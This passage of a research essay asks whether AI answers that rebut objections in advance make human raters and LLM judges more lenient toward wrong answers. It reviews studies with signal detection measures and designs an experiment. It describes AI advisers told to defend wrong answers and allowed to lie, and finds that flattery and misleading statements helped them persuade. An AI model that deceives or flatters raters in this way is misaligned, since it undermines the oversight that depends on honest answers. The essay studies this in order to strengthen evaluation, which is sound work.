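| Minimum wage: the best case for each view, and no verdict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positive test: two reasonable views, one of which stresses rarity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Positive test: sample mix-ups against the detection rate | Yes | No | No |

All three answers pass the check for presence, although two are wrong. Checking for the strongest objection catches only the answer about sample mix-ups. The answer that calls both views reasonable mentions rarity, which is the strongest objection, so only the check on weight catches it.

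Both of the further checks need information from outside the answer. A grader could write down the best objection it can find before reading the answer, so that it isn't limited to the objections the model chose. To check the weight given to an objection, it could compare the answer's wording with a survey of experts, if one exists, or do the calculation, if the question allows one. In the screening problem, the count of 1,000 people gives the result in a few lines. A grader that treats the 1% as irrelevant after a positive result would fail at both checks, because it wouldn't list rarity as the strongest objection or flag an answer that gives it little weight.

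## Do raters miss more errors when a wrong answer deals with objections itself?

No published experiment appears to have given raters the same wrong answer with and without a reply to the decisive objection and counted how many found the error. The closest evidence comes from two experiments in which people saw arguments both for and against an answer. Four experiments in which an adviser tried to talk people out of their own answers are less direct, because the researchers did not control how the adviser dealt with objections. A study of LLM judges is less direct still, because it varied how a rival argument reached the judge, not whether an answer rebutted objections.

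All of this research used right answers as well as wrong ones, which helps to separate greater leniency from poorer judgement.

### More lenient, or less able to tell?

Suppose raters judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Without rebuttals they approve 80 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, and with rebuttals they approve 90 and 55. Fifteen more errors pass. But d′, the measure of discrimination that misinformation researchers use, hardly moves:

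without rebuttals: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.40) ≈ 1.10

with rebuttals: d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.55) ≈ 1.16

What has changed is the raters' willingness to accept an answer of either kind. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for this, the criterion c:

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers approved) + z(share of wrong answers approved)]

A c of 0 means raters lean neither way, and a lower c means they are more ready to approve. Here c falls from −0.29 to −0.70.

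If raters gave scores instead of a plain yes or no, a developer could correct for this by raising the pass mark until only 40 wrong answers passed again. About 82 right answers would still pass, slightly more than before. Now suppose the rebuttals raise approval of wrong answers from 40 to 55 but leave approval of right answers at 80. Then d′ falls to 0.72, and if the pass mark were raised until only 40 wrong answers passed, only about 68 right ones would pass.

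Leniency still does some harm in training if nobody adjusts the standard for approval. If each approval is worth 1 point, right answers in the first example score an average of 0.40 points more than wrong ones without rebuttals, and 0.35 more with them. The reward separates right answers from wrong ones less well, even though the raters can tell them apart as well as before. A single accuracy figure, such as those for judges in debates, cannot show whether raters have become more lenient or worse at telling right from wrong answers.

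AI answers may make people more willing to commit to an answer in general. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice and no reward for accuracy were far more confident and far less accurate. One interpretation in the paper is that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But the advice was usually wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show whether people also became worse at telling good advice from bad.

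### An argument against the answer, with no reply

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) showed people commonsense questions with either the right answer or a wrong one. Half of the 100 questions were about social situations. People rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some also read an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. For example, one question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom", and the argument against it was that many people share a bedroom.

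| People read | Social questions: right answer | Social questions: wrong answer | General questions: right answer | General questions: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Arguments for and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

When raters read both arguments instead of none, the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from 1.77 to 0.97 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.46 on the general ones. This was almost entirely because they rated right answers lower.

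The comparison between the last two rows is closer to the question about rebuttals, because it compares a one-sided message with a non-refutational two-sided one. It is also a fairer comparison, since the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. Adding the argument against an answer lowered the ratings of wrong answers by 0.42 points on the social questions and 0.62 on the general ones, and those of right answers by 0.48 and 0.21. The gap between right and wrong answers therefore stayed about the same on the social questions (1.03 and 0.97) but grew on the general ones (from 1.05 to 1.46). An unanswered objection made people more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, and on the general questions it may also have helped people tell them apart.

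Palta and colleagues gave the same material to 17 language models. The models' ratings also fell when the argument against was added to the argument for, but the gap did not grow on either set, for OpenAI's models or for other developers'. On this evidence, showing an LLM judge an objection makes it stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Oddly, an argument in favour of a right answer lowered people's ratings of it, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. The researchers suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is plausible, readers infer that it is no more than plausible. An unneeded rebuttal might cast doubt on a right answer in the same way. However, some of the drop could also be due to the earlier study having used different raters.

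No objection is decisive for these questions. A bedroom may or may not be shared, and a wrong answer can be true in unusual circumstances, whereas 90% is always wrong for the screening problem as stated. Also, no one replied to the argument against, so the results show how much naming an objection hurts an answer, but not how much of that harm a false reply would undo.

In the older experiment, from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged whether difficult claims based on Wikipedia were true or false, with 16 people in each of five groups. One group read ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. These readers agreed with the verdict 87% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. People who saw only the claims reached the same verdict as ChatGPT 61% of the time when it was right and 51% when it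 was wrong.

By those figures, the explanations made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.25 to 0.74), but readers still missed more errors because they also became much more willing to agree.

Another group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. This made people rely less on ChatGPT when its one-sided explanation would have been wrong, but when that explanation would have been right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Overall, people did no better with both sets of arguments than with plain Wikipedia passages.

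The readers who saw both cases also did not see which side ChatGPT favoured, so the missing verdict could explain part of the effect. Some of the opposing cases were also very poor. One claim was that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The case against it was that plans for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had visited, and that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13. An objection like that could easily make a claim look stronger.

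No team appears to have repeated the two-sided part of the experiment with a newer model. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a better result for one-sided explanations. Its explanations picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how those parts led to the AI system's verdict. People who read them relied on wrong advice no more than people who got no explanation. Whether readers can check an explanation against something may matter more than whether it covers both sides.

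### When a model replies to people's own doubts

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to an exchange about objections. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in three of the four experiments, and GPT-5 or another participant in the other. It argued for an assigned answer, and GPT-4.5's instructions allowed it to lie. The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group, and the fifth conversation measured how much participants still trusted it.

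In the third experiment, an assistant's track record made no detectable difference to how often it persuaded people who never learned the correct answers. In the fifth conversation, both assistants defended a wrong answer against the correct answer that the participant had been most confident about. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that had always been right did so 38% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). Because both were giving wrong advice in that conversation, these figures don't show whether wrong advice persuades better than right advice. When people did get feedback, the figures were 21% for the assistant that had been wrong and 67% for the one that had been right. Raters seldom get such feedback where no answer key exists.

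The researchers had a language model label 3,563 conversations with 14 categories, none of which is preemptive rebuttal. The nearest is "acknowledge", which means validating the other person's point before correcting it, as in "I see why you'd think that, but". The language models did this in 57% of their conversations, and more often when they had to defend a wrong answer. But they were usually replying to something the person had already said.

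In this study, "concession" means that the adviser gave up or changed its mind, not that it made a weak concession. The language models gave up in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, and almost half of their concessions concerned one question. In that question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the model had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5. The correct answer, day 9, takes one step to work out. The model gave up in 54% of these conversations, which suggests that some decisive objections are hard to answer even with false arguments.

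When models acknowledged people's points, they were less likely to persuade them (odds ratio 0.39). For a model that otherwise succeeded 80% of the time, this corresponds to a success rate of about 61%. But people who object more will get more acknowledgements and are also harder to persuade. When Jones and colleagues analysed the labels together, along with how much people disagreed and probed, the link was no longer reliable, though flattery and misleading statements still predicted success. The study therefore gives no evidence that validating and correcting an objection makes a wrong answer more persuasive, and only weak evidence that it backfires.

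A comparison within the third experiment shows what argument as a whole did to people's judgement. Some participants had no conversation and read only a line stating which answer was correct. Among those without feedback, this is how often people switched in the first four rounds when the assistant disagreed with them:

| The assistant | Switch to a right answer | Switch to a wrong answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
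| Only states its answer | 25% | 32% | −0.21 |
| Argues for it in conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.93 |

When the assistant argued for its answer, it led more people into error but also made people far better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Counting only the errors would have suggested that arguments damage judgement. The comparison has weaknesses, because the right and wrong answers came from assistants with different records and the advantage of right answers was not detectable in the first conversation. People could also question the assistant, which a rater with a finished answer cannot do.

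People who were more confident in their own view at the start were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers pooled the conversations in which the models' track records could not affect the result. They estimated that a right answer was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a wrong one for people who had been 90% confident, but only about 1 point more for people who had been 50% confident. Unsure raters would then accept good and bad defences at nearly the same rate. Having studied a subject more, by their own report, did not reliably protect people, but enjoying effortful thought did. Very few participants had advanced training, so the study provides little evidence about experts, who the earlier p × q formula suggests would be the most likely to see through a false reply.

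### How a rebuttal reaches an LLM judge

An LLM judge can receive a rebuttal as a message from someone who disagrees with it, or as one of two texts to compare. Kim and Khashabi (*Challenging the Evaluator*, 2025) tested whether this makes a difference. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. In one condition, the model received the rival reasoning as the user's next message. In the other, it compared the two answers side by side.

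| Rival reasoning appears | Model adopts it when right | Model adopts it when wrong | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the user's next message | 66% | 45% | 0.64 |
| Side by side with the model's answer | 56% | 31% | 0.68 |

The models adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% of the time when the answers were shown side by side. The average of the models' d′ values was almost the same in both conditions, so the conversation made the models more likely to switch answers without making them much worse at judging which answer was right. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o-mini was more easily persuaded when the answers were side by side.

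Models also abandoned right answers more often when the rebuttal included more reasoning. In the more formal style of rebuttal, they did so 16% of the time when they saw only a wrong rival answer, 34% when about half of its reasoning was attached, and 45% when all of it was. These figures don't separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of its length.

Percentages and d′ lead to different conclusions about one blunt message. When the user wrote only that the answer should be, say, C, the models switched 93% of the time if C was right and 76% if it was wrong. This 17-point gap is smaller than the 25 points for side-by-side comparison, and Kim and Khashabi count it among the worst results. But the average d′ is higher, at about 0.89, because it is based on a bell curve, which gives more weight to differences near 100%. If a model gives only a final answer and nobody can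 raise its standard for switching afterwards, the gap in percentages is more useful.

In this study, the rebuttal attacked an answer that the judge had already given. A preemptive rebuttal defends the answer under review, and an LLM judge normally reads it before giving a verdict. The results therefore don't show that preemptive rebuttals work on LLM judges. They do suggest that a developer who wants a judge to consider an outside objection should put the objection beside the answer in a new session rather than in a follow-up message.

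### The missing experiment

A direct test needs questions with known answers, each with one decisive objection to a tempting wrong answer. For every question, the researchers would write six answers. The screening problem would give these:

| | One-sided | Weak objection | Decisive objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, 90% | Gives only reasons for 90% | Dismisses laboratory mix-ups | Replies falsely to the point about rarity |
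| Right answer, 9% | Gives only the calculation | Dismisses laboratory mix-ups | Replies soundly to the point that the test detects 90% of cases |

No objection is decisive against a right answer, so its last version would answer the objection most likely to mislead raters. A pilot group could supply that objection. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) offers a model for this step, since it set out to compare explanations that address the answer a person would probably give with explanations that address a random alternative. As with the leaflets, the one-sided versions would need an extra supporting argument to match the rebuttal.

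Each rater would see one version per question, list any doubts, mark which of them still stood, and give a verdict with a confidence score. The rater would then get the main objection from an independent source, worded the same whichever version they had read, and judge again. The objection would be that the disease is rare if the answer was wrong, and that the test detects 90% of cases if it was right. Some raters would get an irrelevant comment instead, to show how much verdicts change when people simply judge twice.

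The outside objection should be short. A single sentence about rarity is closer to what a rater might think of unaided, while the full count of 1,000 people might convince nearly everyone and leave no difference to measure. The instructions should also avoid putting raters on guard. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants could call up an argument for each of two choices, and the instructions warned that at least one argument was flawed. A warning like that could weaken the effect being tested.

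These invented figures show how the results for wrong answers could turn out:

| Version of the wrong answer | Approve at first | Approve after the objection |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 40% | 15% |
| Decisive objection, if the reply inoculates | 50% | 35% |
| Decisive objection, if the reply merely persuades | 50% | 25% |
| Decisive objection, if the reply backfires | 30% | 15% |

If the reply merely persuades, the answer starts with more support, but the objection still lowers that support by 25 points, as in the one-sided version. If the reply inoculates, support falls by only 15 points and more raters end up approving the error. Both signs are needed to show inoculation, because support also falls by only 15 points in the last row, where many raters had already used the objection to reject the answer.

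Researchers should compare all the raters who read each version. Looking only at raters who approved at first, and counting how many changed their minds, would exaggerate inoculation, because anyone who approved an answer that included the decisive objection had already read that objection and found it unconvincing.

The results might also be mixed. The reply might lower approval from 30% to 25% among raters working alone, because it helps some of them notice the error, but make those it does convince less likely to change their minds when a critic points the error out. False replies would then be less of a risk for a developer whose raters never hear from a critic than for one who relies on a critic to catch the remaining errors.

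The lists of doubts would show whether weak objections distract raters from the decisive one, rarity. They do if fewer raters list rarity after reading the remark about laboratory mix-ups than after reading the one-sided version. Asking raters for doubts may make them look harder, so one group should give verdicts without a list.

The right answers make it possible to calculate d′ and c for both verdicts. If sound replies protected right answers as much as false replies protected wrong ones, rebuttals would have made raters harder to move in general. A fall in d′ would be the worrying result. Raters' satisfaction could not replace these measures. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study with 136 participants, found that people's trust in the AI and satisfaction with its explanations were negatively correlated with their performance.

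The false replies should range from clumsy to polished, since clumsy ones are more likely to backfire. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that people relied less on a mistaken AI the more clearly its explanation exposed the mistake, although the two groups in that comparison had only 15 and 16 participants. If researchers tested only clumsy replies, they could wrongly conclude that naming the decisive objection always makes raters less likely to approve a wrong answer.

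The numbers would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two approval rates, P₁ and P₂, at the usual 5% level, each version needs about

n = 7.84 × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

independent verdicts. A rise from 40% to 50% requires about 385 per version. A rise from 40% to 48%, which is what the average effect in persuasion research would produce, requires about 600. Comparing how much the objection costs each version takes more again, and several verdicts from one person count for less than the same number from different people.

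The experiment would be cheap to run with LLM judges, but it would need many questions and several models, because repeated verdicts from one model on one question add little information. Each judge should get the outside objection both as a follow-up message and in a new session, since this choice mattered a lot in Kim and Khashabi's work. Researchers should also record how much checking the judge does before its verdict, because the judge in the Google DeepMind experiment wrote less and less as the answers it read changed.
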